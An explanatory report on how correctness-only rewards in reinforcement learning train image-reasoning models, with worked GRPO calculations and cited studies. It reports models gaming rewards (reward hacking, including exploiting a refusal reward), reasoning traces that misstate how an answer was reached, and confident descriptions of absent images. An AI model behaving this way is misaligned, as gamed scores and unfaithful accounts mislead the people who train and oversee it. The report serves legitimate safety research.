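# Why rewarding only final answers leaves unsafe reasoning unpunished in AI models that reason about images

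## How models that reason about images are trained

Multimodal reasoning models take images as well as text and write out their reasoning before they answer. A user can photograph a geometry problem, a chart or a medicine label and ask a question about it. Developers build much of this skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored. In a very common version, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, not on the text before it, called the reasoning trace. Some safety researchers see this as a gap, because a model can misread a picture, overlook a danger in it or reason its way into helping with something harmful without being penalized, as long as the final answer is correct. How serious the gap is depends a good deal on the details of the training.

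### From picture to answer

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, used in the Qwen3-VL family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers that describes it. A second, much smaller network compresses each two-by-two block of these lists into one "visual token". A language model then takes in the visual tokens and the question, which is split into ordinary tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes its response one token at a time, choosing each one based on everything before it.

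The response starts with the reasoning trace, between a pair of markers. The final answer follows, often in a box so that a program can find it. The model generates both by predicting the next token. The trace influences the answer because the model conditions on it, but next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a sentence like "the gauge reads 40" matches the image, or that the answer follows from the trace. If either is true, it is because training made it likely.

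### Imitation, then trial and score

After initial training on huge amounts of text and images, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to imitate example responses. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to produce each successive token of the examples. Alibaba's team used about 1.2 million examples for general instruction-following, plus a separate set with long written-out reasoning for the versions that reason. They removed mathematics problems from the second set if a text-only model could solve them without the picture. Where a question had several candidate responses, they removed those with wrong final results and then those that showed clear signs of guessing, which provided a rough check on the reasoning.

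Reinforcement learning doesn't use example responses. Instead, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats thousands of times with new prompts. The reward is the only feedback the model gets, with no explanation of what was good about a response.

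In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a separate network trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which ones they tend to prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a program that verifies the answer, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Sparsity Curse* (2026) explains that the verifier may be an answer checker, some other fixed rule, or a set of tests that run code the model writes.

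*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes how this training works for images. Each training item contains an image, a question and the correct answer. A program extracts the boxed answer from the model's response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning trace, but every token in the response, including the trace, receives the same reward (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, 2025). Rewarding a correct answer therefore makes the model more likely to produce all the text that led to it, even if the reasoning was unsound.

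Literal comparison with an answer key can mark a correct answer wrong, because "0.5" and "one half" are the same answer written differently. Developers therefore often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's output. A judge that reads only the final answer is still checking an outcome, though it accepts more formats.

Many of these projects train their models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO scores each one by how far its reward is from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If two of eight responses are right, each right one scores 1.73 above the average and gets a strong push upward, while each wrong one scores 0.58 below and gets a weaker push down. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's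 rewards. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. Older algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train an additional network to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO doesn't need this network, which saves memory and computing.

A model trained only to maximize reward can end up writing very differently from how it did before. The usual remedy is the KL term, a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) In *V-Rubrics* (2026), an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the reference is a frozen copy of the model saved after SFT.

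This penalty matters more for safety than its size suggests, because when training rewards only correct answers, it is the main thing that might preserve the caution the model learned earlier. It is probably a weak safeguard. It discourages every kind of change, including improvements, and developers compute it on the training prompts. If those prompts are all geometry and charts, the penalty does not directly measure how the model's replies to dangerous requests have changed.

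### Why developers check answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about text-only models, did the most to popularize rewarding correct answers without judging the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers trained a base model with GRPO, without SFT, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. During training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its traces also grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it examples of either.

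DeepSeek considered learned graders for these problems but decided against them. In its experience, large-scale training against a reward model leads to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Retraining the grader to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the training process. The researchers also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back, so they deliberately left the reasoning trace unconstrained.

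Each training step in this run used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece, so its 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million responses, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, which is more than any team of people could read. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls live human evaluation at training scale prohibitively expensive. *RLVP* (2026), which deals with language models that act as agents, describes the final outcome as the only signal that environments can evaluate with few resources. Learned graders can score each reasoning step, but *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Powers Reasoning Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as comparatively hard to train and unstable.

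Fixed rules are harder to fool because they have no learned quirks for the model to exploit. But a rule protects only what it checks, and if it checks the wrong thing, it will reliably train the model to do the wrong thing.

DeepSeek later went beyond checking answers. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added SFT and a small reward for keeping the trace in one language. In a later stage it also added two learned reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. R1-Zero is therefore a fair example of a model trained without rewarding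 or penalizing the content of its reasoning, but R1 is not, although people often cite the two interchangeably.

Developers of image models quickly adopted simple rule-based rewards. Sun and colleagues date substantial progress with them from March 2025, and by mid-May they could list dozens of projects. Qwen3-VL, one of the larger models trained this way, used about 30,000 prompts in its reasoning stage, drawn from mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects in pictures. The team designed every task so that a rule or a program could check the solution. They dropped questions that a strong model failed on all 16 tries, and questions that the model in training already got right more than 90% of the time. The Chinese company Xiaomi also trained MiMo-VL this way. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), a mathematics-checking library graded the model's exam-style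 problems, and its counts were compared with the true counts. For video, the reward was the overlap between the stretch of time the model picked out and the correct one.

Both models learned from more than answer checking. Xiaomi combined RLVR with training on human feedback, and Alibaba followed its reasoning stage with a general stage in which judge models scored open-ended responses against a reference. Qwen3-VL used the algorithm SAPO instead of GRPO, but whether training discourages unsafe reasoning depends more on what the grader rewards than on the algorithm.

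StepFun, another Chinese developer, used a large OpenAI model to judge answers on general visual tasks, and the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) says that this judge also penalised correct answers that rested on flawed or unsupported reasoning. The main RLVR stage ran for 600 rounds of 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or about 4.9 million responses, though some were graded by simpler rules for tasks like pointing at objects. So cost alone no longer explains why a developer would leave the reasoning unchecked, at least if a model does the checking. It is harder to establish whether such a judge assesses reasoning accurately and whether a model can learn to fool it.

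### Three rewards under one name

Papers in this field use "outcome reward" or "outcome-only" for training scores that have little in common except that none is computed from the reasoning trace. Treating these scores as interchangeable leads to bad inferences, because each one trains the model to do something different.

A correctness reward, like the one in the Jia paper, is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if not. It doesn't measure harm. Because it requires an answer key, developers fill the training set with questions that have one. StepFun, for instance, kept a prompt for this stage only if its judge gave the same result in four separate checks. An open-ended request for help with something dangerous has no answer to put in a key, so it is unlikely to be included.

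A safety-verdict reward depends on whether the final response is safe, which a judge model usually decides. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward in training. A judge gives the answer a score from 1 to 10 on criteria that include safety, factual accuracy and fit with the image. The method scores the reasoning separately.

Rewards for format or refusal depend only on the surface of the response. The reward that Yao and colleagues label "outcome-only" is of this kind. Their program receives the researchers' label for each prompt (risky, benign or ambiguous), but not the image or a reference answer. It searches the response for stock phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky prompt, a refusal gains 3 points and anything else loses 3. On a benign prompt, a refusal loses 1.5 points and an answer gains 1.5. On an ambiguous prompt, a refusal gains 2 points and an answer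 only 0.5, so refusing always scores higher, whatever the image shows. The researchers built in this imbalance deliberately to see how models would exploit it. The program also makes small adjustments for length and repetition.

Suppose a user sends a photo of bleach and an ammonia cleaner under a sink and asks how to combine them for a stronger clean. A good response would explain that the mixture gives off toxic gas and suggest using one product at a time. A correctness reward couldn't score this response unless someone had turned the scene into a question with a reference answer. A safety-verdict reward should score it well. If the researchers had marked the prompt as risky, the refusal reward would deduct 3 points because the response contains no refusal phrase, yet it would give full marks to a bare "I cannot assist" from a model that had ignored the photo. Yao and colleagues report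 that "outcome-only" rewards cause severe reward hacking, but their finding is about rewarding refusals and is at best indirect evidence about rewarding correct answers.

### The blind-spot claim

In the introduction to *SaFeR-VLM* (October 2025), Yi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for reasoning remains "outcome-driven" and that it improves accuracy on tasks while safety gets too little attention, "leaving blind spots in harmful or misleading contexts". They cite earlier work by Fang and colleagues on a "reasoning tax", the loss of safety that researchers measure when a model becomes a reasoning model.

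Their examples of such training are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, along with work on mathematical, biomedical and perceptual tasks, so the sentence seems to be a criticism of correctness rewards. (DeepSeek-R1 is an awkward example, because its safety reward took the reasoning trace into account.) Elsewhere in the paper, they also object that existing safety methods mostly act on a model's outputs and leave its reasoning unconstrained. That is closer to an objection to safety-verdict rewards, and either objection could be true without the other.

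The claim motivates their method, but their experiments do not test it. They compare an untrained starting model with versions trained on a judge's scores for the answer, for the reasoning, or for both. They trained no version on answer correctness alone. A direct test would train one model only on answer correctness and measure the safety of its answers and reasoning traces before and after.

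## What a final-answer reward cannot see

Yi and colleagues did not run the experiment that would settle the blind-spot claim, so the claim rests on an argument. Call a reasoning trace safe if it reads the image correctly, takes account of any danger in view and doesn't talk itself into helping with harm. The argument then has four steps:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Some unsafe traces end in answers that earn the reward.
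3. Nothing else in training corrects those traces.
4. Habits that a model picks up on training questions carry over to dangerous images and requests.

If all four steps hold, a model can finish training with unsafe habits that never lowered its reward. Step 1 is true by definition for a correctness reward. Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because no formula can establish how a habit generalizes.

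### From reward to update

Write r for the correctness reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. GRPO's score for a response, called its advantage, is then:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a training item shows the label of a painkiller. Each tablet contains 500 mg, and the label warns against taking more than 8 tablets in 24 hours. The question is how many tablets contain 5 grams in total, and the answer key holds "10". The model writes eight responses:

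| Response | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three divide 5,000 by 500 and never mention the limit | 10 | 1 | +0.77 each |
| One misreads the limit as 18 and calls ten tablets a safe daily dose | 10 | 1 | +0.77 |
| One warns that ten tablets would exceed the daily limit | 10 | 1 | +0.77 |
| One misreads the strength as 250 mg | 20 | 0 | −1.29 |
| One notices the limit and gives the largest permitted dose | 8 | 0 | −1.29 |
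| One asks whether somebody plans to take all the tablets | none | 0 | −1.29 |

Five of the eight responses are correct, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484 = −1.29.

The trace that calls an overdose safe gets the same advantage as the one that warns against it. The response that kept to the label's limit is discouraged as strongly as the one that misread the strength. Its answer, 8, is wrong and a grader should mark it wrong, but that mark lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the sentence about the limit. The effect is larger on easy questions, where wrong answers are rarer, because GRPO gives the rarer result an advantage of greater magnitude. If seven of the eight responses had been correct, the one wrong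 response would have had an advantage of −2.65.

The reasoning goes unscored because of the choice of reward, not because of GRPO itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also describes a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. This version did better than the outcome-only one on the paper's mathematics tests.

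### Why declining scores zero

The response that asked a question scored zero, as it would have on any item with an answer in the key. A refusal, a clarifying question and "I can't tell from this photo" all fail to match that answer. A wrong guess also scores zero, so guessing instead can raise the score but never lower it.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, so answering beats "I don't know" only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 100 it is about 99%. An ordinary correctness reward sets λ to 0, which lowers the threshold to zero, so the model should answer however unsure it is.

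In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four text-only models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. They gave no reward for a wrong answer or a refusal, and they prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Even so, training cut refusals of unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80%. Afterwards the models refused 0% to 16% of such questions, depending on the model and test set.

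The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, usually by removing or blurring a key fact. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, went from declining 2% of unanswerable test problems to declining 90%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by up to seven points, depending on the test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to decline.

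A final-answer reward can teach a model to decline if some training questions have declining as the right answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for naming the missing information when it declines. Neither method helps with questions whose answer key gives an ordinary answer.

A model that reasons about images can decline too rarely either because it misreads the image or because it ignores a problem it has correctly identified. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) gives an example of the second error, involving a photo of unlabelled capsules. The model correctly writes in its trace that nothing identifies the capsules, but then calls the scene clearly safe and gives advice as if they were vitamins. A low score for the final response would look the same if the model had misread the photo.

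The researchers trained two graders on the same example traces: a step grader, which learned from a label on each step, and an outcome grader, which learned only from a label on the final response. Both sets of labels counted declining as correct when the image was ambiguous, so the outcome grader was closer to a safety-verdict reward than to an answer key. The researchers then used each grader to train a separate copy of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested both copies on 931 questions about ambiguous images. The model trained with the outcome grader declined because of the ambiguity 48.3% of the time, about the same as before training (48.7%). The model trained with the step grader did so 61.6% of the time. On clear images, the two models improved by similar amounts.

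The results were less damning for outcome rewards when the researchers scored the same two kinds of training with a different rubric. Under that rubric, training with the outcome grader raised abstention on ambiguous images from 21.8% to 72.5%. The step grader still did better, raising it to 91.1% with less than half as many needless abstentions on clearly safe images (4.8% against 11.7%). Because the results depend so much on the rubric, they need checking by people, but the researchers used a judge model throughout. They also didn't average over repeated runs. The safest reading is that outcome rewards can teach a model to abstain but leave it poor at judging when it should.

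### Failing to penalize is not the same as rewarding

The painkiller example is invented, but models do reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Jia and colleagues show a trace that calculates −11 but gives 10 as its final answer. The response gets full reward because 10 matches the answer key. *AutoRubric* (2025) describes shortcuts and self-contradictions of this kind as prevalent in models that reason about images and are trained on answer correctness. Most of these are logical errors that would endanger nobody, but a trace that misreads a warning would also be rewarded if its final answer were correct.

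Whether this training makes unsafe reasoning more common depends on whether unsafe traces earn the reward more often than safe ones. In the painkiller group, the reward strengthened both the trace that warned about the limit and the trace that misread it, because both ended in the correct answer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into an argument in favour of answer checking. Let p be the share of traces with sound logic, a the chance that a sound trace ends in a correct answer, and b the chance that an unsound one does. The mean reward is then pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting it from a or b and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the average advantage of each kind:

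sound traces: (1 − p)(a − b) ÷ σ

unsound traces: −p(a − b) ÷ σ

If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO on average strengthens sound reasoning and weakens unsound reasoning, even though nobody has graded the reasoning. That assumption is reasonable for mathematics, where a valid derivation is the most dependable way to get the right number. The proof also requires groups that are large enough for stable averages and contain both right and wrong answers.

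The same algebra applies if we replace "sound" and "unsound" with "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose 80% of a model's traces are safe, and safe traces reach the right answer 50% of the time while unsafe ones do so 90% of the time. The average advantage is then −0.16 for a safe trace and +0.65 for an unsafe one, so training shifts the model towards unsafe reasoning. If the two success rates are swapped, the advantages become +0.21 and −0.83, and the same reward makes the model safer. If the rates are equal, both averages are zero. In all three cases the reward does not depend directly on whether the reasoning is safe, but it encourages unsafe reasoning only in the first.

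For safety, unlike logic, there is no general reason to expect one success rate to be higher than the other. Reading a label carefully helps a model both answer correctly and notice a warning. But noticing the warning doesn't help it divide 5,000 by 500, and may lead it to answer 8 instead of 10. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the set of training questions.

### What else could correct the reasoning

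Step 3 is false for DeepSeek-R1 and StepFun's model, because part of their reward depended on the reasoning. It is much more plausible for R1-Zero and research models like Jia and colleagues' baseline, whose content is rewarded only for correctness.

In those models, very little constrains the wording of the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that RLVR alone permits the language of the traces to drift without limit, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps the drift below a fixed bound. The proof shows only that such drift can happen. The paper hypothesises that it does happen as a side effect of discovering new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Wording can also change without making the reasoning less safe, but the proof gives reason to doubt that answer checking will keep traces close to their original form.

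That leaves the KL penalty, whose strength depends on a coefficient, β. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Jia and colleagues used 0.01, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and after the first 400, the penalty discouraged it from moving away from a recent version of itself, not from the model DeepSeek started with.

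A penalty this weak won't preserve a cautious habit that lowers the model's reward. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyse a question with two possible responses, one of which earns more reward. They show that, in the limit of large groups, training settles at a point where the better-rewarded response has a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however unlikely it was at the start, as long as its probability wasn't zero. With β = 0.04, the minimum is 99.8%. They add that the penalty effectively weakens as the model becomes more consistent, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which shrinks.

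### How far safety can move

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion about RLVR. Their theory gives an exact formula for the change in safety.

They picture a model as first choosing a path, meaning a general pattern of reasoning, and then writing the words. For a given prompt, each path r has a fixed chance g(r) of ending in the right answer and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. The starting model chooses path r with probability p(r). Training looks for the mix of paths that maximizes:

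(average of g) − β × (KL divergence from the starting mix)

To find it, give each path a weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), which grows steeply with the path's success rate. Write E(w) for the average weight under the starting model, and define a new mix:

p*(r) = p(r) × w(r) ÷ E(w)

For any mix q, the quantity that training maximizes equals β log E(w) minus β times the KL divergence of q from p*. The first term is the same for every mix. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the best mix. Training multiplies each path's probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to one.

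The average safety of the new mix is E(s × w) ÷ E(w). By the definition of covariance, E(s × w) = E(s) × E(w) + Cov(s, w). Subtracting the original safety, E(s), leaves:

change in safety = Cov(s, w) ÷ E(w)

The covariance is positive if the safer paths tend to be more successful, and negative if they tend to fail. In the main text the researchers present this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their appendix proves an equality, which also gives the direction of the change.

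They reach their hopeful conclusion by adding one assumption, that safety and success are statistically independent across paths. The covariance between the two is then zero, so training does not change safety.

In the earlier example, 80% of traces are safe. If safe and unsafe traces succeed equally often, the formula gives no change in that share at any β. The share falls if safe traces succeed 50% of the time and unsafe ones 90%. The weights here apply to complete responses, each either right or wrong. With β = 1, a right response has weight e, or about 2.72, and a wrong one has weight 1. The average weight is 1.86 for safe responses, 2.55 for unsafe ones and 2.00 overall. The covariance is −0.11, so safety changes by −0.11 ÷ 2.00, or about −0.055, and the safe share falls from 80% to about 74%. With β = 0.1, a right response has about 22,000 times the weight of a wrong one, so nearly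 all responses are right after reweighting. In the starting model, 40% of all responses were safe and right and 18% were unsafe and right, so the safe share becomes 40 ÷ 58, or 69%.

Applying the weights to paths, as Cho and colleagues do, can produce a very different result:

| β | Safe share after weighting complete responses | Safe share after weighting paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 7% |
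| 0.01 | 69% | almost 0% |

In the first column, training can pick out the safe responses that succeed and drop the ones that fail, so safe reasoning never falls below 69%. In the second, success within each path depends on chance, which training can't influence, so the only way to earn more reward is to switch from the safe path to the unsafe one.

Both situations seem possible. If safe traces about the painkiller fail because they sometimes end with 8, the model can learn to mention the limit and still answer 10. If they fail because the label is blurred and an honest reading is close to a guess, the model can't learn a more accurate way to reason safely, and training will replace the safe reasoning with a shortcut that happens to match the answer key.

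### Independence and the optimum

Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward, such as one that is zero outside the target task, can achieve independence. This is believable for text-only arithmetic, where almost any response is harmless, so safety can vary little with success. The assumption is harder to defend for photos of labels, tools and road scenes, where both safety and accuracy depend on what the model detects.

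The assumption fails completely for refusals, because a path that ends in one has a success rate of exactly zero on any question that has an answer key. Suppose the starting model declines 5% of the time and otherwise answers correctly 60% of the time. Weighting by path with β = 0.1 cuts the refusals to about 0.01%. For arithmetic problems, this is an improvement. It becomes a safety problem only if the model also stops declining elsewhere.

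When independence doesn't hold, the researchers use a worst-case bound. The change in safety can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart the old and new mixes are. In the example weighted by path, the bound at β = 1 is 0.18, and the actual change is 0.07. At β = 0.1 the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because a share can't change by more than 1.

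All of these figures describe the optimum, and training may stop well before it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions GRPO's rate of correct answers converges to a fixed value, higher than the reference model's. But two equally accurate models can produce very different proportions of safe traces. Cho and colleagues stopped their training runs early and used a β of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter one. At values that small, even a slight link between safety and success would have a huge effect at the optimum. Stopping early could therefore partly explain why safety holds up in practice, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

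There is a further problem with applying the theorem to GRPO. Cho and colleagues treat GRPO as having the exponential optimum derived above, but Vojnovic and Yun had already shown that it settles somewhere else. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and its penalty behaves like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. In large groups, a path's final probability is its starting probability divided by:

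1 − (the path's reward − the average reward) ÷ (βσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards once training has settled. For the 50% and 90% example, this condition gives a safe share of about 60% at β = 1, lower than the 73% in the table, and about 6.5% at β = 0.1. The error mainly affects the size of the predicted shift, which is still in the same direction and still zero when the two success rates are equal.

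Replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek did, matters more because the theorem measures change from a fixed starting point. If training reached the exponential optimum before each replacement, the weights from each period would multiply together, and R1-Zero's 26 periods would have the same effect as dividing β by 26.

### From training questions to dangerous ones

The theorem's most serious limit is that its proof finds the best mix of paths for each prompt separately, as if training could change the replies to one prompt without affecting any others. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on a geometry problem can also change its reply to a request for help with a weapon.

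The theorem doesn't establish whether safety will fall or hold on such requests. They earn no reward, so every path has the same weight and the covariance is zero. This would imply that safety shouldn't change only if the KL penalty held the model in place on those requests, but the penalty, like the reward, covers only the training prompts.

Step 4 therefore needs evidence, and some evidence suggests that habits learned on one kind of task spread to others. Shi and colleagues trained four models only on mathematics, yet the models also became less willing to admit ignorance on unanswerable factual questions, declining between 1% and 16% of them. When the training data included unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the factual questions, up from 9% with ordinary training. However, a model can stop saying "I don't know" and still refuse to help with harm, because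 admitting ignorance depends on noticing missing information, while refusing depends on recognizing a bad purpose.

Most evidence on how training affects refusals of harmful requests comes from supervised fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews work in which fewer than 100 steps of training on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a sharp drop in the first five steps. It also cites a finding that changing one particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. How much harmless training damages safety may therefore depend on which weights it changes.

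RLVR may well change a model differently from supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote, whereas RLVR strengthens responses that the model already produces. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares the two for this reason, along with supervised fine-tuning that includes a KL penalty. In Cho and colleagues' text-only experiments, harmfulness rose clearly after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed on average after RLVR, so we can't assume that the older results from supervised fine-tuning apply to models that learn from a final-answer reward.

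## Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

Models earn full reward for faulty reasoning in ordinary training on harmless geometry problems, charts and puzzles. Several research groups have measured how often this happens and whether it gets worse as training goes on. Most looked for only one kind of fault, and a trace without that kind can still have others.

### Four faults

The easiest fault to detect is a contradiction between the trace and the answer, as in Jia and colleagues' example, where the model works out −11 but puts 10 in the answer box. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) gives another example, in which a model had to pick the nearer of two objects in a photo. The model describes the refrigerator as smaller and more distant than the door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. The term "reasoning-answer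 inconsistency" usually covers both these contradictions and traces that never justify the answer.

A reasoning trace can agree with its answer and still describe things the image doesn't show. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about images that weren't attached. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time.

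A trace may also give a false account of how the model got its answer. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' photos, coloured boxes marked the two objects, and the researchers sometimes thickened one box's outline. When a visual cue like this changed a model's answer, the trace seldom mentioned it. Every statement about distance in such a trace could be true, and the answer could follow from them, even though the model chose that answer because of the thicker outline.

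A trace can be unsafe without having any of these faults. In the painkiller example, a trace that ignores the daily limit can still read the tablet's strength correctly, support the answer 10 and accurately describe how the model reached it. Inconsistency rates therefore indicate how loosely a correctness reward controls the reasoning, but not how dangerous the reasoning is.

### Accuracy without support

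Jia and colleagues trained four copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the same image questions. The reward for one copy depended only on correctness, while the reward for the other three also included a score for their reasoning. They tested each copy on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two covering a wider range of subjects. A judge model extracted the conclusion of each reasoning trace and compared it with the final answer. We call the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their traces "consistent accuracy".

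| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Correctness reward only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With step scores | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With single-response scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With group ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Training on correctness alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but consistent accuracy, which counts only correct answers supported by their reasoning traces, rose by just 0.1 points. The share of correct answers with traces that didn't support them rose from about 3% to 12%. Consistent accuracy improved on three benchmarks and fell on the other two, with the larger drop on MMMU, a set of college-level questions (from 52.6% to 48.2%).

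Consistent accuracy climbed to about 51% within the first 30 training steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140, while ordinary accuracy held up. The share of all responses, right or wrong, that were inconsistent rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Wen and colleagues argue that answer checking favours sound reasoning, which may be true of the first phase of this run but isn't true of the rest.

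On multiple-choice questions, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning if it works out a value, fails to find it among the options and picks the nearest one. Correct answers that were inconsistent with the model's reasoning rose from 2.4% to 7.0% on these questions. They also rose from 0.2% to 3.1% on questions without options, often because the model derived one result and then gave another as its final answer without a new derivation.

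A second run on the same image data gave milder results. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.9% and consistent accuracy from 47.2% to 49.9%, so about 70% of the accuracy gain came from answers with consistent reasoning. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic word problems. On the image benchmarks, this copy's consistent accuracy rose to 50.7%, and its overall inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4%.

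Answer checking therefore doesn't make reasoning less consistent in every case. In the training logs for the GSM8K run, the judge flagged at most 0.4% of the sampled responses as inconsistent, so there were few bad traces to reward. In the image run, it flagged 6% to 11%, and many of those responses had earned a good score. This may explain why the data mattered. However, the two datasets differ in more than the presence of pictures, so the comparison can't show that images caused the difference.

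The 7-billion-parameter version started with a lower rate of correct but inconsistent answers than the 3-billion-parameter one, but the rate rose in both.

### Three ways to score the reasoning

To score steps, Jia and colleagues had a separate model mark each step of the trace true or false, then added the average mark to the correctness reward. This kept inconsistency down, but accuracy barely changed. They suspect that the model in training soon began to write in ways unlike the text the step scorer was trained on.

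The judge for single-response scores was gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI. It read one response at a time and rated the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1.

In group ranking, the same judge compared all the correct responses to a prompt at once and ranked them, with ties allowed. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge puts A first, B and C level, and D last. Each correct response gets one point for every correct response ranked below it and half a point for each tie. Its points are then divided by three, the number of comparisons, which gives scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method subtracts the average score, 0.5, and adds the correctness reward of 1, so the totals are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Each wrong response gets 0.

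The group's mean reward is 0.5, so GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.79, B and C +0.89 each, and D 0, although D's answer is correct. A correctness reward alone would have given all four +1. Ranking also lets the model learn from prompts that it answers correctly every time, where a correctness reward gives no signal. This may partly explain why accuracy rose too.

Ranking's lead over single-response scoring is harder to interpret because the ranking judge received the reference answer, while the single-response judge had only the question and the response. The researchers say ranking gives steadier scores, since its rewards varied 38% less when they ran the judge repeatedly on the same responses. But ranking always gives wrong responses a reward of zero, which would lower the average variation by itself.

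A more important limitation is that gpt-oss-20b was not given the images. Its instructions for single-response scoring were not to count a plausible reference to the image as an error. Both methods therefore rewarded coherence directly but visual grounding only indirectly, by requiring a correct answer. The judge that measured inconsistency also received only text, and it sometimes flagged sound responses because the meaning of option "B" appeared only in the picture. The step scorer did receive the image, but a consistency test couldn't show whether using that scorer improved grounding.

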